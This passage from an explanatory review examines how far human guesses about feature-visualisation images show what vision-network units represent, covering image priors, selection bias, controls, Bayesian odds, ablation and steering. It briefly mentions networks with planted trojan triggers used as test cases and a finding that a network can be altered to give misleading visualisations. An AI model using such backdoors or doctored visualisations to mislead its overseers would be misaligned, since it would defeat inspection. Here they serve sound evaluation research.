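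An inner unit has more influence on its image because the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most. VITAL also weights activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, which should keep out things like the grass behind a bird. But the resulting image is close to a summary of photographs the researcher could have shown directly.

Görgün and colleagues found in their own tests that the images depended heavily on the reference photographs. When they chose photographs without regard to class or activation, the images became incoherent. When they mixed 20 photographs from outside the class into the references, CLIP's accuracy at naming the class fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. The visualised network still classified 99.9 per cent of the images correctly, so its accuracy did not indicate how recognisable the images were to another observer.

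People seem to find VITAL's images easier to name. In one part of a study with 58 participants, each person described nine images without knowing the classes, and a text model compared the descriptions with the class names. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion, another method that uses feature statistics. This part covered only nine classes.

In a second study, 42 people did the task with covered photographs. For inner units, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. No group did the task without visualisations, but people who did a similar task without them in MACO's pilot scored 83 per cent. Much of the 87 per cent may therefore come from the photographs themselves.

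### Trained generators

A trained generator restricts the search to images it can produce. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator $G$ that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, $y$, into an image. They adjusted $y$, rather than the pixels, to maximise $a(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert$. The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had learned the overall structure of objects as well as local details.

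They also argue that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This inference is weak with this prior because photographs of lawn mowers usually contain grass. A generator trained on photographs may draw both even if the unit responds only to the mower.

The generator also worked well on a network of the same design trained to recognise places on a different set of photographs. But image quality fell for networks of other designs, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. If people guessed the concept correctly for fewer of ResNet-50's images, the cause might be a poor match between the generator and the network rather than the network's features.

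Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that pass brain activity to a text-to-image generator. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods still produced realistic pictures that differed greatly from the shapes.

### Staying as close as possible to natural images

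Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the trade-off into an explicit objective. Instead of one best image, they look for a whole distribution $q$ of images. It should be as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images while the average activation $s(x)$ of the feature reaches a chosen level $m$:

$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)]\ge m.$$

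The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p)]$, measures how far $q$ departs from $p$ and is zero if they are the same. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta\ge 0$ is just large enough for the average activation to reach $m$. To see why this is the closest distribution, one can write the divergence of any other $q$ as

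$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)]-\log Z(\beta).$$

If $q$ meets the requirement, the sum of the last two terms is at least as large as it is for $q_\beta$, and the first term is zero only when $q$ equals $q_\beta$.

The formula also shows exactly what the prior decides. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\frac{q_\beta(x_1)}{q_\beta(x_2)}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\,e^{\beta(s(x_1)-s(x_2))}.$$

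If both images activate the feature equally, the exponential is 1 and the prior alone determines how often the method shows one relative to the other. If tigers and striped scarves activate a feature equally, but tigers are 20 times as common in the photographs used to build the prior, the method will show 20 tigers for every scarf, and guessers will say "tiger".

A distribution does avoid the problem with random static, where the single most probable image is an untypical grey square. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for static with $d$ independent pixel values, the probability that a sample falls within half the typical distance from that square is at most $e^{-9d/64}$. For 1,000 values, this bound is about $10^{-61}$.

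Their method, EnergyDPS, samples approximately from $q_\beta$ using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The model starts from noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image and adjusts it to raise the feature's activation. It doesn't use text prompts, because many features are hard to describe well in words. On one feature, a method that searches for a written prompt reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the others.

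Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a version of Gemini 3, compared three image-making methods on 100 sparse-autoencoder features of DINOv3. They saw four images at a time without being told which method made them, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged about 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer, which adjusts the prompt of a text-to-image model.

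All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest, but its lead over MACO varied widely. One rater gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. Because the features are unlabelled, the concept that raters see clearly may be the wrong one. Raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS, but a prior that favours common objects could produce some agreement by itself.

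The diffusion model's prior can't explain everything, because the same model gave very different results for different targets. GPT-5.4 rated the images for 74 per cent of randomly chosen autoencoder features as reasonably clear, compared with 28 per cent for randomly chosen single units.

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally. They added a second objective that rewarded images for matching a prompt about a great white shark. As the match improved, the content of the pictures changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They use this result to argue against adding other objectives. It also means that when several pictures activate the feature about equally, the prior determines which one the method produces.

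The image also depends on the target activation. One feature produced green, court-like surfaces at low activation and a tennis ball at high activation, so a guesser might answer "court" in the first case and "ball" in the second.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a diffusion model trained only on faces. One automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result and acknowledge that even a broad one may miss things that influence the network but don't look natural. A more direct test would be to have people describe images from both priors and see whether they name the same concept.

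### Features inside an image generator

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualise internal features of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They generate a picture while artificially strengthening the chosen feature, then run 100 steps of gradient ascent starting from that picture. When they started from random noise instead, the images for every channel and autoencoder feature they tested still looked like noise at the end.

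This dependence makes it hard to tell whether the optimiser found the content or kept what was already in the starting picture. For one autoencoder feature, the evidence suggests that the optimiser found it. The feature's visualisations showed diagonal strokes across different random seeds, although the starting pictures had no consistent diagonal structure. The dataset images that activated the feature had little in common except a diagonal composition.

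In another result, a house-like pattern came from the random seed, not the channel. It appeared in one channel's picture at a weak setting, and also in the pictures for unrelated channels with the same seed. Someone who saw only the first channel's picture might well have answered "house".

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images themselves and did no human study, on the grounds that there is no accepted measure of interpretability.

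### Choosing what to show

A researcher who knows the answer can raise the success rate simply by choosing which image to show. Suppose that an uninformative run produces something resembling the target 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one such image in 20 independent runs is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

If the researcher picked the best run for each of 20 concepts by eye, about 13 of the images would look like their concept, compared with about one if the researcher showed the first run of each. Guessers who haven't been told the concepts can still do well, because the researcher used knowledge of the concepts to pick the images.

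Picking the closest match can mislead even when there are only a few images to choose from. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled brain recordings so that they no longer contained information about the pictures people had seen. They then generated five images for each picture and kept the one most similar to the original, as an earlier study had done. The results still looked convincing.

Keeping the run with the highest activation avoids the problem but won't necessarily select the clearest image. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

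Adjusting the settings by eye is a slower form of the same selection. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski changed one group of settings at a time and kept a change only if the images looked better. One feature they visualised looked like a muddy crowd under weak constraints and like cables under stronger ones. The dataset images also showed cables, so the stronger constraints may have helped the optimiser escape a poor local maximum. But a researcher who expects cables is likely to stop adjusting the settings once cables appear.

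Szokalski and Modrzejewski also ran each feature with and without added noise and reported the better result. After the first round of tuning, they kept only the features whose starting pictures looked most promising. This is reasonable for developing a method, but it can't show how often the method works. Choosing features by eye also biases comparisons between methods, since features that one method happens to show clearly will favour that method.

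Researchers can partly remedy this by choosing the settings on one set of features and keeping them for a guessing test on another. This prevents them from tuning the images towards particular answers, but the settings will still favour recognisable images.

### Separating the sources

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) raise a similar concern about reconstructing imagined pictures from brain activity, where a generator can score highly for realism and similarity with hardly any help from the brain signal. They propose measuring how much the score depends on the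 brain signal by comparing it with the score from an uninformative signal, but they haven't yet validated this measure.

Experimenters can run similar comparisons for feature visualisations, with the same questions and the same rules for grading answers.

| Control | What a high score would mean | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the prior alone | The prior often draws the target without help | VITAL's references already depend on the target |
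| Random directions in the same layer | Clear images don't require a specially chosen direction | These directions still contain learned information |
| The same method on an untrained network | The content doesn't come from the network's training | The optimisation may simply fail |

When a feature or random direction has no known answer, the experimenter can count how often people independently give the same name.

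Shirakawa and colleagues suggest another check. They gave the generator the exact features of a known picture, without using brain data. The text-guided methods produced pictures with a similar meaning but a different appearance, so even perfect decoding wouldn't have recovered what the person saw. For feature visualisation, an experimenter could record a network's activations for a photograph and optimise an image to match them. If a photograph of a plain triangle produces an image of a mountain, the prior is adding content.

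Using several methods on the same feature also helps, provided their priors differ. If separate groups see a wing in MACO's images and in EnergyDPS's images, neither method's prior alone is likely to explain it. But both methods rely on natural photographs, so they could share a bias. If the methods disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit whose images varied drastically between methods, which they attribute to the unit responding to several things.

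To keep selection from biasing the result, experimenters also need to write down the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them before anyone looks at the images.

None of the human studies of MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS showed people images made from an untrained network. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, because EnergyDPS takes about 96 seconds per image on one high-end processor, so making four images for each of 100 features would take about 11 hours.

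## What does a correct or failed guess show about the network's internal representations?

Suppose an experimenter runs all these controls, and people who see the images for one unit still answer "tiger" much more often than people who see images from an untrained network. The conclusion that the network represents tigers with this unit depends on four separate claims, and the guesses support some of them better than others.

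| Claim | What a correct guess contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The image carries information about tigers | Direct evidence, if the score beats a measured chance level | Enough concepts, good foils |
| The information came from the unit | Little by itself | Images from the prior alone, from an untrained network and from other targets |
| The unit responds to tigers in photographs | Indirect evidence | Photographs with and without tigers |
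| The network uses the unit when it recognises tigers | Almost nothing | Removing or strengthening the unit |

The tiger in the visualisation may have come from the image prior. Even if the unit does respond to tigers in photographs, later layers may give it almost no weight, in which case the network would recognise tigers equally well without it.

A correct guess does not establish any of the three assumptions that Leavitt and Morcos say pictures of single units encourage. These assumptions are that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly delimited part of what the network does, and that the unit's behaviour is representative of the network's.

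What a correct guess shows depends on how researchers know the right answer. When they plant a trojan, they have already measured how often a fork makes the network answer "cicada", so a correct guess is evidence about the visualisation method and adds little about the network. With a concept vector, researchers know that the word "giraffe" produced the direction, but not whether pictures of giraffes produce it too, so a correct guess is evidence about the network itself. An unlabelled unit has no known right answer, so a guess is only a hypothesis to test.

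### How far a correct guess should shift belief

Let $E$ be the claim that the unit responds specifically to tigers. By Bayes' rule, a correct guess changes the odds on $E$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(E\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{not }E\mid\text{correct})}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid E)}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not }E)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose $E$ has a probability of 50 per cent before the test, and a guesser chooses "tiger" 60 per cent of the time if $E$ is true. If $E$ is false, the guesser picks at random from eight options and chooses "tiger" 12.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is $0.6/0.125=4.8$, so a guess of "tiger" raises the probability of $E$ from 50 to about 83 per cent.

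Suppose the image prior often produces big cats and the foils are easy to rule out, so guessers choose "tiger" 40 per cent of the time even if $E$ is false. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same correct answer raises belief in $E$ to only 60 per cent.

The table adds the effect of a wrong guess and two more cases, again starting from even odds.

| Success rate if $E$ is true | Success rate if $E$ is false | Belief after a correct guess | Belief after a wrong guess |
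|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5% | 83% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| 95% | 12.5% | 88% | 5% |

The third row resembles free naming with an unreliable method. Successes are rare but very informative, and failures tell the experimenter little.

"Not $E$" covers many possibilities, and a guess may not distinguish them from $E$. If the real alternative is a unit for orange and black stripes, people might answer "tiger" 60 per cent of the time for that unit too. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a correct answer would give no reason to think the unit represents tigers rather than stripes.

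Adding guessers doesn't solve this, because their answers aren't independent. If the prior has produced a tiger, everyone will see it. Ten independent correct answers would raise a ratio of 1.5 to $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, and belief would reach 98 per cent. But in the extreme case where an image looks like a tiger either to everyone or to no one, ten correct answers provide no more evidence than one, and belief stays at 60 per cent.

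Even odds may also be too high a starting point for one unit among thousands. If the initial belief is 10 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 4.8 raises it only to about 35 per cent.

### Does the network process the image like a photograph?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes visualisations the way it processes photographs. They used the 2017 method to make visualisations of GoogLeNet's output units, ten for each of ten randomly chosen classes, and recorded the activations each image produced in every layer. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations like those from photographs of cats.

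They measured similarity by rank correlation, $\rho$, and put it on a scale set by photographs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation, same class}}-\rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}}-\rho_{\text{different classes}}}.$$

The last two terms compare photographs with other photographs. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

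The score was near zero throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of cats produced activations about as similar to those from visualisations of cats as to those from photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualisations do badly only because they are unusual inputs, using two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In almost every layer, photographs of the same class in these collections produced much more similar activations than visualisations and photographs did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though visualisations may be far stranger than any unfamiliar photograph.

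Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for this method and network, but the correlation compares activations position by position. Visualisations often repeat fragments across the image, so some of the gap may come from their layout.

A correct guess can identify what a unit responds to without showing how the network recognises it. An output unit for "cat" responds to photographs of cats, so someone who guesses "cat" is right. But the visualisation may activate that unit through different earlier units than photographs do, so whiskers in the picture don't show that the network recognises real cats by their whiskers.

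Passing the check wouldn't prove that an image is faithful either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but a guesser would probably say "cow". They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

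### Why a maximum does not describe the whole response

Even a perfect visualisation shows only where a unit's response is highest. Imagine a row of images that changes gradually from the one that activates a unit least, at $x=0$, to the one that activates it most, at $x=1$. Here are two possible units:

$$f_1(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le\tfrac12\\ 2x-1 & x>\tfrac12\end{cases}\qquad f_2(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le\tfrac12\\ 1 & x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

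Both units have activation 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so the same two images can serve as visualisations of either unit. But halfway along the row, the first unit has activation 0 and the second has activation 1. Any activation someone predicts there from the visualisations will be wrong by at least one half for one of the units. Someone who ignored the images and always predicted one half would never be wrong by more than that.

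Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for any rule that turns visualisations into predictions and any unit whose response varies, there is another unit with the same visualisations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range on some image. This holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks trained to fit data, and even functions that only increase or only decrease. In all these cases, the visualisations can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

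Guarantees require already knowing a lot about the function. If it is known to be constant, or a straight line with a single input, the two extremes determine it completely. If it is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next, the extremes can at least show which of them a new activation is closer to.

The theorem assumes that the viewer sees the true minimum and maximum and knows both activations. These assumptions favour feature visualisation, because real optimisers find only local maxima. But success requires the prediction to hold for every possible image, including static that no camera would produce. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly produce, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how often it does.

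Geirhos and colleagues reconcile their theorem with the prediction tests, in which Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, by noting that a person's way of reading visualisations may suit a particular unit. The theorem implies only that it would fail for some other unit with the same visualisations, and the person cannot know beforehand which of the two they are looking at. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on natural images tends to produce units that people read correctly.

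The human results suggest that an optimised image often does show what a unit responds to, at least for the photographs that activate the unit most. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, as one would expect if these images show only what produces the unit's highest activations.

Geirhos and colleagues also looked at whether simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people predicted better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (the correlation between the angle of change and their scores was −0.36). A broader measure of simplicity showed no relationship with the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

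The image that most activates a polysemantic unit is an especially poor summary of it. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 20 for the best image of a cat and 19 for the best image of a car. An optimiser that finds the true maximum will show only the cat, even if cars are much more common in the photographs people care about. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also notes that gradient methods either blend all of a unit's meanings into an unintelligible image or show one and leave out the rest.

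*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows a unit whose image looks like a mixture of a scuba diver and a turtle, and suggests that the unit may represent "something underwater". Someone who answered "turtle" would have recognised part of the image but missed what the turtle and the diver have in common.

Starting the optimisation from different images can reveal more meanings, but it may take many runs. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of producing the car, ten independent runs will all miss it with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$.

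A guess that misses some of a unit's meanings is more informative when those meanings are related. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a unit that responds to knives, forks and spoons with one that responds to dice and poetry. Guessing "fork" for the first unit is too narrow but still a useful clue, while guessing "dice" for the second gives no hint of poetry. According to the paper, deciding which meanings count as related is still subjective.

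### Why failure rarely shows absence

Wybitul and colleagues note that a recognisable image shows that text and image representations align, but an unrecognisable one doesn't prove that they are misaligned, because the optimisation may have failed. For example, people in the trojan survey did about as well as chance on the style triggers, although the network had certainly learned them.

People may fail to guess the concept because the optimiser stopped at a poor local maximum. An experimenter can check for this by comparing how strongly the image and ordinary photographs activate the feature. If the photographs activate it more strongly, the search has failed, and there is no point in asking people what the image shows. A high activation doesn't rule out the other explanations for a failed guess.

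A guess may also fail because the image prior excluded the right picture. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that their constraints are sometimes too strict and hide real alignment, so a method with a different prior might succeed.

A guess sometimes fails because the guesser lacks the knowledge or vocabulary to name the concept. A person who knows little about birds may say "bird" for a feature that responds to one species, and someone may see a pattern without having a word for it. A matching task, or a forced choice with photographs as options, can detect this partial success.

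Finally, the concept may have no typical appearance. Wybitul and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why famous people, nationalities and language-model tasks scored almost zero. This is plausible for "translating" but not for famous people, whose faces make them recognisable in pictures. For them, it seems more likely that the method failed or that GPT-5 couldn't or wouldn't name the face.

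The choice of layer can have a similar effect. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the layers at which steering (adding a concept's direction to the activations) worked for different kinds of concept. In Gemma 3 4B, abstract concepts were concentrated in the last layers, so an image of "philosophy" optimised at layer 1 might fail because that layer is too early. Emotions were concentrated in intermediate layers, roughly where Wybitul and colleagues' images for the same model became almost unrecognisable. If the two results concern the same layers, the failed images can't mean that emotions are absent there.

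A failed guess is informative when the method has a good record. In the last row of the earlier table, the method works for 95 per cent of the units that respond to their concept, and one wrong guess lowers the belief that a unit does so to 5 per cent. An experimenter would have to establish such a record by testing the method on similar features with known meanings. Casper and colleagues' best method had a success rate of only 47 per cent on triggers that the network had demonstrably learned, so a failure with that method would be weak evidence.

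### Photographs with and without the concept

The simplest way to follow up a guess is to run new photographs through the network. If the guess is "tiger", the unit should respond to photographs of tigers and not to others, including those of striped scarves. For Geirhos and colleagues' unit, the experimenter would need photographs of cows on grass, cows on a beach, and grass without cows. A unit that responds to both sets of grass photographs but not to cows on a beach is a grass unit, whatever its visualisation looks like.

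The choice of score matters because the difference in average activation between photographs that fit a name and those that don't can stay almost the same when the name is too narrow. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 photographs contain a tiger, and the unit's activation is 10 for those and 0 for the rest. The name "tiger" then gives a difference of 10. If the proposed name fits only five of the tiger photographs, the average is still 10 for those five and only $50/995\approx 0.05$ for the others. The difference is still about 9.95, although the name covers only half of the photographs that activate the unit.

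This measure fails Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, as do many other common ones. Only five of the 18 they tested passed. One of the five is intersection over union, the number of photographs that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. In the tiger example, it falls from 1 to 0.5. For their imaginary pet unit, it gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal", so it penalises names that are too narrow or too broad.

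Some properties nearly always occur together in photographs, and no selection of existing pictures will separate them. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore change a sparse-autoencoder feature inside the network and turn the result back into a picture. If $h$ is the activation vector of a patch, $z_k$ the strength of the feature there and $w_k$ its direction, the edited vector is

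$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ changes nothing, and setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature's contribution. A trained decoder then generates an image from the edited vectors. In one example, the photographs that most strongly activated a feature suggested pale tail feathers, but also a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail turned bright white.

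To test whether such edits help, they asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more, for 1,000 features in each combination of dataset and vision model. For DINOv3 and one set of bird photographs, it was right 62.8 per cent of the time with only a written description of the feature, and 66.3 per cent with the photographs that activated it most. Adding photographs that activated the feature weakly raised this to 73.0 per cent, and adding the edited pictures raised it to 74.8 per cent. The edits helped in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than two points each time, which was a smaller gain than from adding a few well-chosen photographs that activated the feature weakly.

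The edited pictures also share a weakness with optimised images, because the decoder may add content of its own. When Gu and colleagues ran edited pictures back through the network, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time.

### Removing the feature

A unit can pass every test with photographs and still have no effect on what the network does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders whose directions matched the true features perfectly. The match is only a correlation until someone intervenes on a direction and sees the expected change in behaviour.

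One intervention is to set the unit to zero and measure what the network can no longer do, focusing on the concept that people named. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit that responded to beds. Removing it made the network much worse at recognising bed-related classes but hardly lowered overall accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the unit didn't matter.

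Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating predictions in advance and in detail. If single units matter for recognising curves, removing a unit that responds to curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective unit should reduce it further. If the network relies more on directions across many units, removing such a direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit.

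If removing a unit has no effect, that is again only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. When two units respond to tigers and either is enough for the network to recognise them, removing one changes nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such redundancy can make removal experiments misleading. Leavitt and Morcos mention a language-model unit that responds to the sentiment of a text. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

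A clear effect shows that the trained network depends on the unit, but not that the network had to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising units during training for responding selectively to particular classes. The networks still worked, and some improved.

### Steering with the feature

Steering strengthens a feature instead of removing it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used it to get descriptions of features from a vision-language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, gave each model a plain white image, and added one feature's direction to the activations at every position:

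$$h'=h+\alpha w_i.$$

They then asked the model to describe the image. Since the image was blank, anything specific in the answer had to come from the added direction or from the language model's own tendencies. Random directions of the same length produced much worse descriptions, so those tendencies can't explain most of the result.

For comparison, the researchers had the same models describe the five photographs that activated each feature most. They scored a description by generating new images from it and calculating the probability that such an image would activate the feature more than a random photograph would, with 0.5 being chance. For the middle layer of Gemma's encoder, the probability was 0.68 for steering, 0.79 for photographs with heat maps, and 0.84 for the two together.

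Steering alone gave worse descriptions, but its errors differed from those made with photographs. For one feature, the model described a bird on a branch among blossoms when given photographs, and thin, intertwining branches with dark berries when steered. The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well the descriptions matched the active regions. For InternVL3, the description from photographs with heat maps named an animal in 125 cases where steering gave a background. These cases show that steering can catch the error of naming an animal instead of its background, but not how common that error is, because the researchers picked the features for their large differences.

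Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions from photographs tended to be better when they agreed with those from steering. An experimenter could check human guesses the same way. If people guess "tiger" after seeing an optimised image, and the model outputs "tiger" when the feature is added to its activations for a blank image, an image prior can't explain both answers.

Steering may have no effect because of a flaw in the experiment. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature, so the first version of the test pushed it the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero. The size of the language model also matters, since larger versions of Gemma gave better descriptions of the same encoder's features.

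A positive result shows that the rest of the model can interpret the direction as branches. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when it processes a photograph of a real tree, because the researchers added it everywhere at once, at a strength they chose to get good descriptions. To test that, they would have to remove the direction while the model processes photographs of branches and see whether it stops mentioning branches.
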